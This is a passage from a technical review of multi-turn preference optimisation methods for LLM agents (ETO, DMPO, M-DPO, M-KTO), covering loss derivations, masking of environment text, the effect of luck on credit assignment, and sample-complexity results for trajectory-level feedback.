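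| Imitation only | 63.1 | 67.4 | 53.0 | 60.0 | 67.2 |
| Imitation, then the agent's own successes | 63.6 | 71.6 | 54.3 | 62.9 | 66.4 |
| Imitation, then PPO | 64.2 | 59.4 | 51.7 | 22.1 | 29.1 |
| ETO | 67.4 | 73.8 | 65.0 | 68.6 | 72.4 |

ETO had the highest score in every column, but additional rounds eventually lowered its scores. On WebShop and ScienceWorld, scores rose for two rounds and later fell. On ALFWorld, only the first round helped, and the second left the agent worse than imitation alone. Song and colleagues attribute the declines to overfitting, since every round reuses the same tasks and expert conversations.

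ETO also depends on the imitation phase. When the team skipped this phase on WebShop and built pairs only from the untuned model's own attempts, the model's score fell from 17.9 to 12.5. Fine-tuning the model on its own successes raised the score to 48.4, and applying ETO then raised it to 51.2.

Other teams have had worse results with ETO. Lan, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Expert Failures Improves LLM Agent Tuning*, used it to train Llama 3 8B, with GPT-4 as the expert. The ETO agent completed 42.0% of WebShop tasks, while an agent that only imitated the expert's successes completed 46.4%. On ScienceWorld the figures were 57.5% and 61.0%. Their set-up was harder because the agents received only a success or failure result, with no partial scores.

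*Turn-level Multiscale Density Ratio Estimation for LLM Agents* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports mixed results for ETO with Qwen2.5-7B. Compared with imitation alone, ETO raised ALFWorld scores from 70.7 to 75.0 on seen tasks and from 83.6 to 86.6 on unseen ones, but it lowered the score on seen ScienceWorld tasks from 71.8 to 69.1. ETO can improve an agent, but a developer can't count on it to do so for a new model or environment.

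### Experts on one side, failures on the other

Song and colleagues acknowledge that ETO treats a failed attempt as though the agent had gone wrong from the start. Lan and colleagues describe a WebShop run in which GPT-3.5 clicked on a table lamp while searching for a black wall lamp, then corrected the mistake by going back to the search page. The run still failed, so a method that rejects whole runs would discourage the correction along with the mistake.

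The pairs also differ in who wrote them. The expert usually wrote the preferred conversation and the agent the rejected one, so the policy can lower its loss by picking up the expert's habits of style. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, worked out how informative such habits are. Suppose a feature such as bold text appears in a share p_c of the preferred author's replies and p_r of the other author's. Someone who looks only at that feature, and guesses when it doesn't help, will pick the preferred reply with probability

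$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|$$

If the expert uses bold text in 80% of replies and the agent in 30%, bold text alone is enough to identify the winner 75% of the time. Collecting more pairs from the same expert and agent does not change this figure.

Curci and colleagues tested the idea on single replies. A larger model wrote every preferred reply and a smaller model from the same family wrote every rejected one. Training on data from single pairs of models lowered a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model's average over four benchmarks by 0.1 points. The same model gained 4.8 points when it trained on replies from many models, ranked by an LLM judge. Models trained on the single-pair data did worse on the benchmarks even though they ranked their training data much more accurately. For one pair of models, a simple classifier that saw only formatting separated the preferred replies from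 the rejected ones perfectly.

The effect is probably weaker in ETO, because the agent has just learned to imitate the expert and the two should write alike. The ETO experiments didn't measure this. A simple check would be to train a classifier to tell the two sides apart by style before training the agent.

DPO's loss depends only on the gap between the two sides, so it can improve while both conversations become less likely, as *Rethinking DPO* (2025) describes. This is another weakness, and it matters when the agent would rarely produce the expert's conversation itself. Suppose training lowers the log-probability of conversation A by 5 and that of B by 25. With β = 0.1, Δ is 2 and the implied probability that A is preferred rises to 88%. But the agent is now about 150 times less likely to produce A. The lost probability goes to conversations outside the pair, which may be better or worse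 than both A and B.

### Where the single-turn proof breaks

Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents* that the derivation of DPO for single replies does not carry over to conversations.

Applying the single-turn solution at every turn would give

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

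where π* is the ideal policy and Z(x) is the normalising term, which depends on the state x. It cancels between two replies to the same prompt, but conversations A and B reach turn four in different states. Subtracting one total from the other leaves log Z for A's state minus log Z for B's, and computing either would mean adding up over every message the agent could possibly write. Unequal lengths make this worse. If B had six turns, its last two terms would have nothing in A to cancel against.

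The objection is weaker when the environment is predictable. The single-turn solution ignores a turn's later effects. If each turn also gets credit for those effects, the normalising term for every state after the first is added once and subtracted once. Only the opening state's term is left, and A and B share it, so it drops out when they are compared. Song and colleagues get the same result by normalising over whole conversations, so that Z depends only on the task.

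This repair fails if a customer might answer the same message in several ways. The ideal mix of conversations would then contain more of her convenient answers, and no change to the agent's policy can make her give them. (M-DPO, a related method, deals with unpredictable replies.)

### Deriving DMPO

Shi and colleagues instead change what the KL penalty measures. Their method is Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization (DMPO), and it starts from the occupancy measure:

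$$d^{\pi}(x,y) = \frac{1-\gamma}{1-\gamma^{H}} \sum_{h=1}^{H} \gamma^{\,h-1}\, P(x_h = x,\; y_h = y \mid \pi)$$

This is how often an agent with policy π is in state x and takes turn y. The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later turns count for less, and the fraction in front makes the values add up to one.

The new objective maximises the average reward under this measure, minus a penalty for moving away from the reference policy's measure:

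$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim d^{\pi}}[\,r(x,y)\,] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(d^{\pi} \,\|\, d^{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big)$$

The motivation comes from research on imitation learning. An agent that has only copied experts has never seen the situations that follow its own mistakes, so one mistake tends to lead to more. Matching an expert's occupancy measure should steer the agent back towards familiar situations.

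The algebra from DPO now gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{d^{\pi^*}(x,y)}{d^{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}(x,y)} + \beta \log Z$$

Z is now a single number, because the occupancy measure is one distribution over all states and turns. But Z still doesn't cancel between conversations of different lengths. Summing discounted rewards over H turns multiplies β log Z by 1 + γ + … + γ^(H−1). With γ = 0.9, this factor is 3.44 for four turns and 4.69 for six, so a difference of 1.25 × β log Z remains in the comparison.

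Shi and colleagues remove the residue by length normalisation, which divides each conversation's total by its own multiplier. Each side then contains β log Z exactly once, so it cancels. With this division, the method now assumes that the judge compares average rewards per turn instead of totals.

The occupancy ratios remain. A state contains the whole conversation so far, so there is only one way to reach it. Its probability is the product of the agent's turns up to that point and the environment's replies. The replies have the same probabilities under both policies and cancel, which leaves

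$$\log \frac{d^{\pi}(x_h,y_h)}{d^{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}(x_h,y_h)} = \sum_{k=1}^{h} \log \frac{\pi(y_k \mid x_k)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_k \mid x_k)}$$

Turn one therefore appears in the ratio for every turn of the conversation, while the last turn appears only in its own. Collecting the terms for turn k gives its weight:

$$\phi(k,H) = \frac{\gamma^{k-1} + \dots + \gamma^{H-1}}{1 + \dots + \gamma^{H-1}} = \frac{\gamma^{k-1} - \gamma^{H}}{1-\gamma^{H}}$$

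The finished loss is the trajectory-level DPO loss with each turn's log-ratio multiplied by φ:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DMPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \sum_{k=1}^{H_w} \phi(k,H_w) \log \frac{\pi(y_k^w \mid x_k^w)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_k^w \mid x_k^w)} - \beta \sum_{k=1}^{H_l} \phi(k,H_l) \log \frac{\pi(y_k^l \mid x_k^l)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_k^l \mid x_k^l)}\right)$$

Since the weights are the only difference between the two losses, any benefit of the occupancy measure has to come through them. For four turns at a discount of 0.9 they are as follows:

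| Turn | True advantage in A | True advantage in B | DPO weight | DMPO weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Ask for the order number | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2. Look up the order | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 3. Check the rules (A) or promise a refund (B) | +0.28 | −0.42 | 1 | 0.45 |
| 4. Close | +0.10 | −0.20 | 1 | 0.21 |

A turn's weight depends on its position, not on what it contributed. Asking for the order number gets the largest weight, though it made no difference to the result. If the agent had checked the rules and then misread them in its last message, that message would have caused the failure in the refund case but had the smallest weight.

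Length normalisation also gives the same turn different weights in conversations of different lengths. In a six-turn conversation, the second turn has a weight of 0.79, not 0.71. If B had six turns, the database lookup in the shared prefix would no longer cancel. Training would push the lookup's probability down slightly, by 0.08 of the usual factor, only because the conversation that went wrong was longer.

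Shi and colleagues acknowledge that no loss can rigorously optimise the RL objective in multi-turn dynamic environments in general, and they call DMPO a good approximation. This is because the ideal occupancy measure may be impossible to achieve. In the refund example, only the final turn earns a reward. With β = 0.1, the formula multiplies the occupancy of a correct close by e^10, or about 22,000, relative to the turns before it. The ideal agent would have to close conversations far more often than it opened them, which is impossible.

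### What DMPO gained

The experiments use the same three environments and kind of pairs as ETO. The rejected conversations include ones full of repeated actions or meaningless words in the "noisy" setting, but not in the "clean" setting. Each cell shows the average reward with DPO, then with DMPO. In the clean column, the DPO method is ETO.

| Test | Clean, Llama 2 7B | Noisy, Llama 2 7B | Noisy, Mistral 7B |
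|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 0.698 → 0.701 | 0.641 → 0.666 | 0.637 → 0.643 |
| ScienceWorld seen | 0.685 → 0.724 | 0.601 → 0.619 | 0.700 → 0.708 |
| ScienceWorld unseen | 0.611 → 0.617 | 0.576 → 0.584 | 0.629 → 0.651 |
| ALFWorld seen | not tested | 0.474 → 0.433 | 0.745 → 0.742 |
| ALFWorld unseen | not tested | 0.540 → 0.550 | 0.883 → 0.888 |

DMPO scored higher in most of these comparisons, usually by a point or two. Its gain on WebShop in the clean setting is no larger than the spread between training runs. The two biggest differences in the table are a gain of 0.039 on seen ScienceWorld tasks and a loss of 0.041 on seen ALFWorld tasks.

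Choosing better pairs improved scores more than changing the loss did. Cleaning the data raised DMPO's score on seen ScienceWorld tasks from 0.619 to 0.724. On ALFWorld, both Llama agents trained on noisy data scored below the 0.600 and 0.672 that Song and colleagues reported for imitation alone, so training on these failures may have made the agents worse.

The gap between ETO and DMPO is also smaller than the gap between two teams' runs of ETO. On ScienceWorld, Song and colleagues reported scores of 73.8 and 65.0 for ETO, while Shi and colleagues got 68.5 and 61.1. DMPO's scores of 72.4 and 61.7 are higher than the second pair but lower than the first. Zhao and colleagues' comparison of the two methods on seen ALFWorld tasks is misleading. They list DMPO at 43.3 and ETO at 68.6, but the 43.3 matches DMPO's result in the noisy setting.

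The best evidence for DMPO's weights comes from an experiment in which Shi and colleagues sorted noisy failures from ScienceWorld into three groups by length and trained Mistral on equal numbers of pairs from each. DPO's performance dropped quickly as the failures got longer, while DMPO's stayed fairly steady. Long failures often end in pages of repetition, and low weights on late turns reduce the effect of that repetition on training. In line with this, a small discount factor worked best on noisy WebShop data and a larger one on clean data.

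Other methods handle unequal lengths differently. For single replies, Curci and colleagues divide each log-ratio by the number of tokens, which reduces the bias towards long answers. *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2025) cuts both replies to the same length, on the grounds that a good opening usually leads to a good reply. Cutting is riskier for agents, whose decisive mistake may come after the cut. *Mobile GUI Agent Privacy Personalization with Trajectory Induced Preference Optimization* (2026) trains phone agents for users with different attitudes to privacy. It aligns two runs step by step and fills the gaps with "no action" placeholders. These carry no preference but still enter the loss, so the method reduces their influence. It also gives more weight to the steps where privacy matters.

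### Trajectory-level DPO since 2025

Trajectory-level DPO is now often used as a baseline for new methods. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used it as one in *SWEET-RL*, which trained agents to write code and web pages with a simulated human partner. Their method, which trains a critic to score each turn, beat earlier multi-turn methods by about six percentage points.

Zhao and colleagues kept the pairs of whole conversations but weighted each turn by the agent's confidence, whereas DMPO weights it by position. A turn gets a higher weight if the agent trained only by imitation gives it a low probability. In one failed run, that agent's confidence dropped at turns 10 and 11, where the run went wrong. Adding these weights to DPO raised the score on seen ScienceWorld tasks from ETO's 69.1 to 72.3, but the scores on seen ALFWorld tasks were about the same (75.0 and 74.8). Low confidence is only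 a rough sign of a mistake. If the shop's agent habitually made rash promises, it would be confident about them, and they would get a low weight.

Trajectory-level DPO has failed most clearly in safety training. In *SafeBranch*, Lee, Jeong and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated household robot that often finished its tasks unsafely. One task was to put a peach on a dirty plate, and the safe way was to wipe the plate first. After training on pairs of safe and unsafe runs, the robot still put the peach on the dirty plate and stopped.

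After training on pairs of whole runs, the model completed a 0.000 share of tasks safely, compared with 0.031 before training. These figures fit a test with 32 tasks, where 0.031 is a single success, so training probably made no difference. A model trained to imitate safe runs reached 0.219, and one trained on pairs of actions from the same moment, one safe and one unsafe, reached 0.281. Lee and colleagues explain that two whole runs differ in many steps, so the one difference that matters for safety gets lost among the rest. Using pairs in which both runs had the same task success did not help.

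Truong and colleagues use trajectory-level DPO as one part of a larger loss. On GAIA, a test for general assistants, that part alone raised accuracy from 17.2% for an untrained agent to 21.3%. Adding comparisons between similar moments in the two runs raised it to 36.2%. Hierarchical Preference Learning also adds shorter comparisons, while *Agentic-DPO* (2026) keeps the expert conversations but turns each expert action into a separate preference. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to RL training, advises against pairing whole runs. Citing another source, it says that doing so lowers the success rate by about 6.5%.

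Shorter comparisons are not always better, however. Song and colleagues also tried ETO with pairs of single actions, judging each action by the final reward of the run that followed. On WebShop, this version scored 8.3 with the usual settings and 62.8 with much gentler updates, compared with 67.4 for whole conversations. They suspect that the final reward did not measure the quality of a single action accurately enough.

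## How should training treat words the agent did not write?

Customer replies and tool outputs can take up much of a trajectory. In the 50,000 computer-terminal sessions used in *Don't Mask the Environment* (Zhang, Makhija et al., 2026), about 45% of the tokens came from the terminal. Developers normally mask such text in preference training, so that no update raises or lowers its probability. But masking does not stop a customer's reply from affecting how the conversation ends, and therefore the verdict.

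### Why the loss leaves these words out

The customer's words cancel in the trajectory-level loss only if the loss uses the true probability of her replies. An unmasked loss would instead use the probabilities that the language model assigns to her words, which change during training. In conversation B, the customer thanks the agent for its rash promise. Without a mask, training would push down the model's probability for her thank-you, although the agent never writes her replies.

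A model trained on tool output may also memorise things it should look up. *ReToolSQL* (2026), which trains agents to query databases, warns that an unmasked loss rewards the model for reproducing the rows of particular databases. Its mask removes those rows from the loss but keeps them in the context, because the agent needs to read a result before deciding what to do next. Mistakes in the mask are easy to miss, so *What Broke & Why* advises building it piece by piece as the conversation unfolds, and stopping the program if the mask and the text differ in length or if no agent tokens are left.

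### What the masked loss leaves out

In *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024) work out when the masked loss is correct. They start from the usual objective, which is the expected score u of the whole trajectory minus β times the KL divergence at every turn, and solve it backwards from the last turn.

At the last turn there is no future to consider, so the single-turn solution from DPO applies. One turn earlier, the agent can choose its message but not the customer's reply o, so the Q-value of the message is an average over the possible replies:

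$$Q(x_h,y_h) = \mathbb{E}_{o_h}\big[V(x_{h+1})\big], \qquad Q(x_H,y_H) = u(\tau)$$

Here V is the value of a state, meaning the result that the ideal policy can expect from there after paying the KL price. (Q also assumes that the agent continues with the ideal policy, not its current one.) At every turn, the ideal policy and the value are

$$\pi^*(y \mid x_h) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x_h)\, e^{(Q(x_h,y) - V(x_h))/\beta}, \qquad V(x_h) = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\, e^{Q(x_h,y)/\beta}$$

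Taking logarithms gives β log(π*/π_ref) = Q − V for each turn. Adding up the turns and rearranging splits the score into three parts:

$$u(\tau) = \underbrace{\beta \sum_{h=1}^{H} \log \frac{\pi^*(y_h \mid x_h)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_h \mid x_h)}}_{\text{agent's choices}} + \underbrace{V(x_1)}_{\text{starting value}} + \underbrace{\sum_{h=1}^{H-1} \Big( V(x_{h+1}) - \mathbb{E}_{o_h}[V(x_{h+1})] \Big)}_{\text{luck}}$$

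The last part measures how much better each reply was for the agent than the average reply to the same message. Pan and Schölkopf (2024), in *Skill or Luck?*, derive a similar split without the KL penalty. They treat the environment as a second player, "nature", whose moves have their own advantages, and call the agent's contribution skill and nature's contribution luck.

When a judge compares two conversations about the same task, the starting values cancel, so the difference in score is the difference in the agent's choices plus the difference in luck. Multi-turn DPO (M-DPO) uses only the agent's choices, since its loss is the trajectory-level DPO loss with the environment's text masked. The derivation shows that this loss is exact only when the luck term is zero, which happens when the conversation so far fully determines each of the environment's replies. M-DPO doesn't correct for unpredictable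 replies.

Xiong and colleagues also bound the error. With probability at least 0.9, the luck term is at most four times the square root of the sum of the variances that the replies add to V. The bound for sixteen equally unpredictable replies is therefore four times the bound for one reply.

The same derivation leads to a version that needs no pairs. KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimization) learns from single attempts with a label of good or bad, and M-KTO extends it to conversations. Write L(τ) for the sum of log(π/π_ref) over the agent's turns. With equal weight on good and bad examples, the loss for one conversation is

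$$1 - \sigma\big(\beta(L(\tau) - z_0)\big) \ \text{ if good}, \qquad 1 - \sigma\big(\beta(z_0 - L(\tau))\big) \ \text{ if bad}$$

where z₀ is the policy's average KL divergence from the reference over a whole conversation. Training pushes L above this level for good conversations and below it for bad ones. This would suit a shop that has one conversation per customer and a thumbs up or down for each. But without a second conversation about the same task, the starting value has nothing to cancel against, so a hard request can count against the agent just as an unlucky reply can.

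### A kind customer and a hostile one

Suppose the shop's agent always opens with the same words. Half the customers react kindly, and the expected result is then 0.9. The other half react with hostility, and it is then 0.3. The average is 0.6, so the luck is +0.3 in one case and −0.3 in the other, a difference of 0.6 that the agent did not cause.

Suppose the agent is a little careless with the kind customer, whose conversation scores 0.8, and unusually patient with the hostile one, whose conversation scores 0.5.

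| | Kind customer | Hostile customer |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Luck | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Agent's later turns | −0.1 | +0.2 |
| Final score | 0.8 | 0.5 |

Under Bradley–Terry, a judge prefers the kind customer's conversation 57% of the time. To reproduce this rate, M-DPO must score the agent's part of that conversation 0.3 higher than the agent's part of the other, but the correct difference is −0.3. The opening is the same in both conversations and cancels, so the whole error of 0.6 falls on the later turns. M-DPO therefore learns to favour the careless handling over the patient handling, even when all the customers' words are masked.

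Whether such errors average out over many conversations depends on the method. Sakib (2026), in *Luck Is Not Skill*, proves that they do for a form of GRPO that compares each fresh rollout with the mean of the others in its group. With this method, luck makes individual updates noisier but leaves the expected update correct. Xiong and colleagues say that M-DPO's loss, however, is biased when replies are random and cannot lead to the optimal policy.

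### M-DPO and M-KTO on mathematics

Xiong and colleagues tested their methods on models that solve mathematics problems by writing Python code, reading the interpreter's output, and continuing for up to six turns. The models first learned to imitate 510,000 solutions written by a larger model. They then went through three rounds of preference training, each on a third of 60,000 problems. In each round, the researchers collected 30 attempts per problem, 20 from the current model and 10 from the previous version. They paired a random attempt that reached the correct answer with a random one that did not. They discarded attempts that gave the right answer straight after the code had failed, since the model had probably memorised the answer.

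The three baselines were RAFT, ordinary DPO and ordinary KTO. RAFT fine-tunes the model on its own correct attempts. Ordinary DPO and KTO treat the whole trajectory as one reply and include the interpreter's output in the loss. The table gives accuracy in percent on GSM8K (grade-school word problems), then on MATH (harder problems from algebra, geometry and other fields).

| Model | Imitation only | RAFT | DPO, unmasked | M-DPO | KTO, unmasked | M-KTO |
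|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 77.5 / 46.1 | 79.2 / 47.3 | 81.7 / 48.9 | 83.9 / 51.2 | 80.6 / 49.0 | 82.1 / 49.5 |
| CodeGemma 1.1 7B | 77.3 / 46.4 | 78.8 / 48.4 | 79.1 / 48.9 | 81.5 / 50.1 | 80.2 / 48.6 | 81.6 / 49.6 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 77.8 / 42.7 | 79.8 / 43.7 | 79.8 / 45.1 | 82.3 / 47.5 | 81.3 / 46.3 | 81.7 / 46.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 84.1 / 51.0 | 84.2 / 52.6 | 85.2 / 53.1 | 86.3 / 54.5 | 85.4 / 52.9 | 86.1 / 54.5 |

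M-DPO beat unmasked DPO in all eight comparisons, by 1.1 to 2.5 points, and M-KTO beat unmasked KTO by 0.4 to 1.6 points. These are good tests of masking, but they provide no evidence about luck, because luck plays almost no part in an interpreter's replies.

Other choices mattered at least as much as the mask. Each round used the previous round's model as its reference policy. Keeping the original reference throughout lowered Gemma 1.1's scores from 83.9 to 79.9 on GSM8K and from 51.2 to 48.0 on MATH, a bigger drop than from removing the mask. Collecting attempts only from the current model lowered the scores to 83.1 and 49.5, which the team attributes to less varied data. When a model could make more than 16 attempts at each problem, preference training no longer improved its chance of solving the problem at least once, so the training mostly made models more reliable on problems they could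 already solve.

DPO tends to make even the preferred trajectory less likely, and a common remedy is to add an imitation loss on that trajectory. *Training a Generally Curious Agent* (2025) combines such a loss with masked multi-turn DPO. Xiong and colleagues also tested the remedy and found that it lowered the well-trained Gemma's GSM8K score by 2.2 points. But for a Gemma with only 100 steps of imitation training, it raised the score after one round from 57.8 to 61.0.

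Xiong and colleagues conclude that learning to predict the interpreter's messages usually hurts reasoning. Zhang, Makhija and colleagues' results suggest a narrower conclusion. They trained agents to predict the terminal's output during the imitation phase, then ran GRPO with that output masked as usual. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, their 4-billion-parameter agent solved 7.2% of tasks at the first attempt, against 5.6% for an agent whose imitation phase also masked the output. At 8 billion parameters, the agent trained to predict the output did worse on single attempts (11.0% against 12.3%) but solved more tasks at least once in 16 attempts (27.0% against 23.6%).

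The two findings are compatible. An imitation loss teaches the model what a terminal prints after a command. Unmasked DPO lowers the probability of the interpreter's output in the losing trajectory, even though the code did produce that output. So the harm may come from applying the preference label to the environment's output, not from learning to predict it.

### Interpreters, faulty tools and people

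A code interpreter nearly meets M-DPO's condition because the same code normally produces the same output, unless it uses random numbers or runs out of time. Many other tools are less predictable. Sakib built a simulated back office where each eligible tool call had a 25% chance of a fault, such as an error, a rate limit or an out-of-date record. He ran the same agent on 16 tasks, eight times under each of eight sets of faults. The set of faults explained 33% to 38% of the variation in the agent's reward before training and 44% to 53% afterwards. Sakib chose the faults so that luck would matter, so these figures are weak evidence of how often real tools fail.

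Human users are further from meeting the condition than web pages and terminals are. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of simulated environments, treats users separately because they behave randomly, have preferences, and leave things unsaid. For example, the same customer might answer a question patiently in the morning and angrily at night.

An agent's success can depend partly on the user. In *AutoForge*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2025) tested one trained agent on the customer-service benchmark τ²-Bench and changed only the model that played the customer, from GPT-4.1 to the more capable GPT-5. The agent's success rate rose from 76.3% to 90.4% on telecom tasks, in which customers also have to use tools, and by 1.5 percentage points on both retail and airline tasks. The experiment measures the difference between two simulated customers, not how much one customer varies between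 conversations, but the agent doesn't control either kind of variation.

### Taking luck out of the verdict

Xiong and colleagues propose estimating the luck in each conversation and adding the difference to DPO's margin:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\Delta + C_w - C_l\big)$$

where Δ is the same as in the trajectory-level loss, and C_w and C_l are the luck terms of the preferred and rejected conversations. For the two customers, C_w − C_l is 0.6, so Δ has to be −0.3, which is the correct value. But estimating C means training a network to predict the value of each state, and avoiding such networks was much of DPO's appeal. They left the idea for future work, and later tests of related remedies mostly use GRPO or PPO.

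One of these remedies is to subtract a baseline for each state. Subtracting the value expected after the customer's reply credits the agent's later turns correctly, with 0.8 − 0.9 = −0.1 for the kind customer and 0.5 − 0.3 = +0.2 for the hostile one. GRPO instead subtracts the group mean. If that mean is 0.6, the careless turns with the kind customer get +0.2 and the patient turns with the hostile one get −0.1, before GRPO rescales them. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that the group mean estimates only the value of the starting state, so the error grows as later states diverge from it. *Learning Without Critics?* (2025) likewise found that, in classical control tasks, baselines of this kind can't separate good moves from bad ones within a trajectory.

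Larger groups don't solve this. *Le Critique* (2026) calculates that doubling a group from 8 to 16 rollouts reduces the typical error of its mean from 0.19 to 0.13 on a task that the model solves half the time, but the smaller error may not help beyond the first token. *Turn-PPO* (2025) instead trains a critic to estimate a value for each turn, but a good critic is hard to get. *Hista and Numca* (2026) compared critics' estimates with averages over sampled continuations on reasoning problems, and found that the critics PPO trains for language models regularly collapse to a simple baseline that gives no useful guidance. A critic that assigned 0.6 to both customers' replies would be no better than the group mean.

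Another remedy is to sample several replies to the same message and average the results. For the agent's opening, a single reply gives an estimate of either 0.9 or 0.3, each off by 0.3. An average over nine replies is typically off by 0.1. *Dialogue Model Optimization via Agent Game and Adaptive Tree-based GRPO* (2026) does something similar. It grows a tree of simulated conversations and scores each reply partly by the average reward of the branches that follow it. Wu and colleagues also simulated futures, but they varied only how far ahead they looked, so their experiments don't test averaging. Averaging needs a simulator, because a real customer can't answer the same message nine times, and it reduces only the kinds of luck that the simulator reproduces.

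A simulator also lets developers expose every rollout in a group to the same random events. If all eight rollouts face the hostile customer, the differences in score mostly reflect how the agent handled her. Sakib tested this with tool faults, training a 2-billion-parameter agent with GRPO three times with shared faults and three times with independent ones. In the final test with faults, agents trained with shared faults completed 66.8% of tasks, and the others completed 61.8%. Agents trained with shared faults did better at the end in all three pairs of runs, but in one pair the agent with independent faults did slightly better over the whole of training, so the result missed the standard Sakib had set in advance. When the randomness came from a grader that wrongly failed 10% of correct attempts, sharing it made almost no difference to learning.

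Sharing random faults across a group's rollouts also has drawbacks. In more than half of the groups with shared faults, every rollout got the same reward, so the group gave no training signal. This happened in about 13% of the other groups. Sakib also constructs a simple case in which sharing makes the rewards easier to compare but more than doubles the variance of the gradient. The method can extend to users' words. *Not Every User Says It All* blanks out random sentences in a simulated user's replies, and on one of its benchmarks it blanks out the same sentences in every rollout of a task. That set-up did not test whether sharing helps.

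Cai and colleagues discard some of the unlucky conversations. An LLM checks each conversation against the simulated user's instructions, looking for user mistakes such as invented or missing information. Conversations with such mistakes don't count towards the group's mean or the loss. Without this filter, the agent's reward declined late in training, which the team attributes to penalties for correct actions after the user had made the task impossible. This evidence comes from training curves, not benchmark scores. The filter also misses some unlucky conversations, because a hostile customer who gives the right order number has made no mistake. Discarding her conversation as well would give the agent less practice with the customers it finds hardest.

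## How much does one verdict per conversation tell the learner?

A verdict comparing two conversations gives at most one bit of information, however long the conversations are. Suppose an agent has to make ten choices with two options each. Identifying the right one of the 1,024 possible combinations takes ten bits, so it requires at least ten verdicts, even with a perfect judge and a perfectly predictable customer. Usually it requires far more verdicts, because most of them give much less than one bit about the choices that matter.

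### Several explanations for the same verdict

In the refund example, the agent in conversation A checks the rules at turn three and closes correctly at turn four, while the agent in conversation B does worse at both turns. Suppose that scores add up over turns and that A beats B by one point. The check could be worth 0.8 and the correct close 0.2, or the other way round. Any number of verdicts between A and B would fit both explanations, because the verdicts depend only on the sum.

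Comparing A with a third conversation, C, could show whether the check is worth 0.8 or 0.2. In C, the agent promises a refund without checking, then takes the promise back in its last turn. A and C both end honestly, so the difference between their scores is the value of the check alone. Under Bradley–Terry, a judge prefers A to C 69% of the time if the check is worth 0.8 and 55% of the time if it is worth 0.2. About a hundred verdicts would usually be enough to tell which value is right.

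But the agent may never produce a conversation like C. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example in which a learner stays stuck permanently for this reason. An agent takes two steps and sees only the total reward. Its choice at step one makes no difference, and at step two it can pick option 1 or option 2.

| | Step one | Step two, option 1 | Step two, option 2 | Total with option 1 | Total with option 2 |
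|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rewards | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Rival explanation | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.39 |

Both explanations predict a total of 0.39 when the agent picks option 2, and under the rival explanation option 2 is the better choice. A learner that settles on the rival explanation before planning will therefore pick option 2 every time and never collect the evidence that would rule that explanation out. It loses only 0.01 per attempt, but more attempts do not correct the mistake. Chen and colleagues' algorithm chooses the explanation and the plan together, favouring the combination with the highest predicted total that is consistent with the data. Under the true rewards, option 1 has a total of 0.40, so the agent eventually tries it.

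For a fixed dataset, theorists express this requirement as a coverage coefficient:

$$C = \max_{x,\,y}\; \frac{d^{\pi^*}(x,y)}{d^{\text{data}}(x,y)}$$

The numerator is how often the best policy reaches state x and takes turn y, and the denominator is how often that state and turn appear in the data. If the shop's agent checks the rules in 60% of its recorded conversations and the best agent always does, the ratio at turn three is 1.7. If the recorded agent checks only 2% of the time, the ratio is 50. If it always makes a rash promise instead of checking, the ratio is infinite, and no method can learn the value of checking from those records.

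### Learning from recorded conversations

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) proved in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that, under standard coverage assumptions, learning from one outcome per trajectory is statistically no harder than learning from a reward at every step, up to a factor polynomial in the horizon H. A polynomial factor such as H² grows with length, but far more slowly than an exponential one such as 2^H.

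Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, worked out how large the factor is for a fixed dataset. In their setting, each step has a hidden reward between 0 and 1, and each recorded trajectory comes with one label whose average value is the sum of those rewards. Their algorithm, OPAC, looks for step rewards that add up to the recorded labels and uses them to estimate the value of each turn. Where the data leave room for doubt, it assumes the worse possibility. Ignoring logarithmic factors, it gets within ε of the best policy's expected score after about

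$$n \approx \frac{C\,H^4}{\varepsilon^2}$$

trajectories. They also prove that some problems require this many, whatever the algorithm.

The hard problem is a chain of H steps with two options each, one of which is better by a small amount Δ. The agent that produced the data chose between them at random with equal probability. Each trajectory gets one label, success or failure, and its probability of success is its total score divided by the maximum score, H. One wrong choice lowers the total by Δ, so it lowers the probability of success by only Δ/H. Detecting a change of that size takes about (H/Δ)² trajectories. An agent that gets a fixed share of its choices wrong loses about HΔ, so to come within ε of the best score, a learner has to detect differences as small as Δ = ε/H. Substituting this into (H/Δ)² gives about H⁴/ε² trajectories.

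Ren and Xie cite a lower bound of H³/ε² for learners that see the reward at every step, and conclude that having only a single label multiplies the number of trajectories needed by H. Nothing else in the chain could explain the increase, because the environment is fully predictable and the coverage coefficient is only 2. The gap is even wider on this chain, because a learner that saw each reward could detect Δ directly with about 1/Δ² trajectories, or H²/ε². The H³ bound comes from problems that are hard for other reasons.

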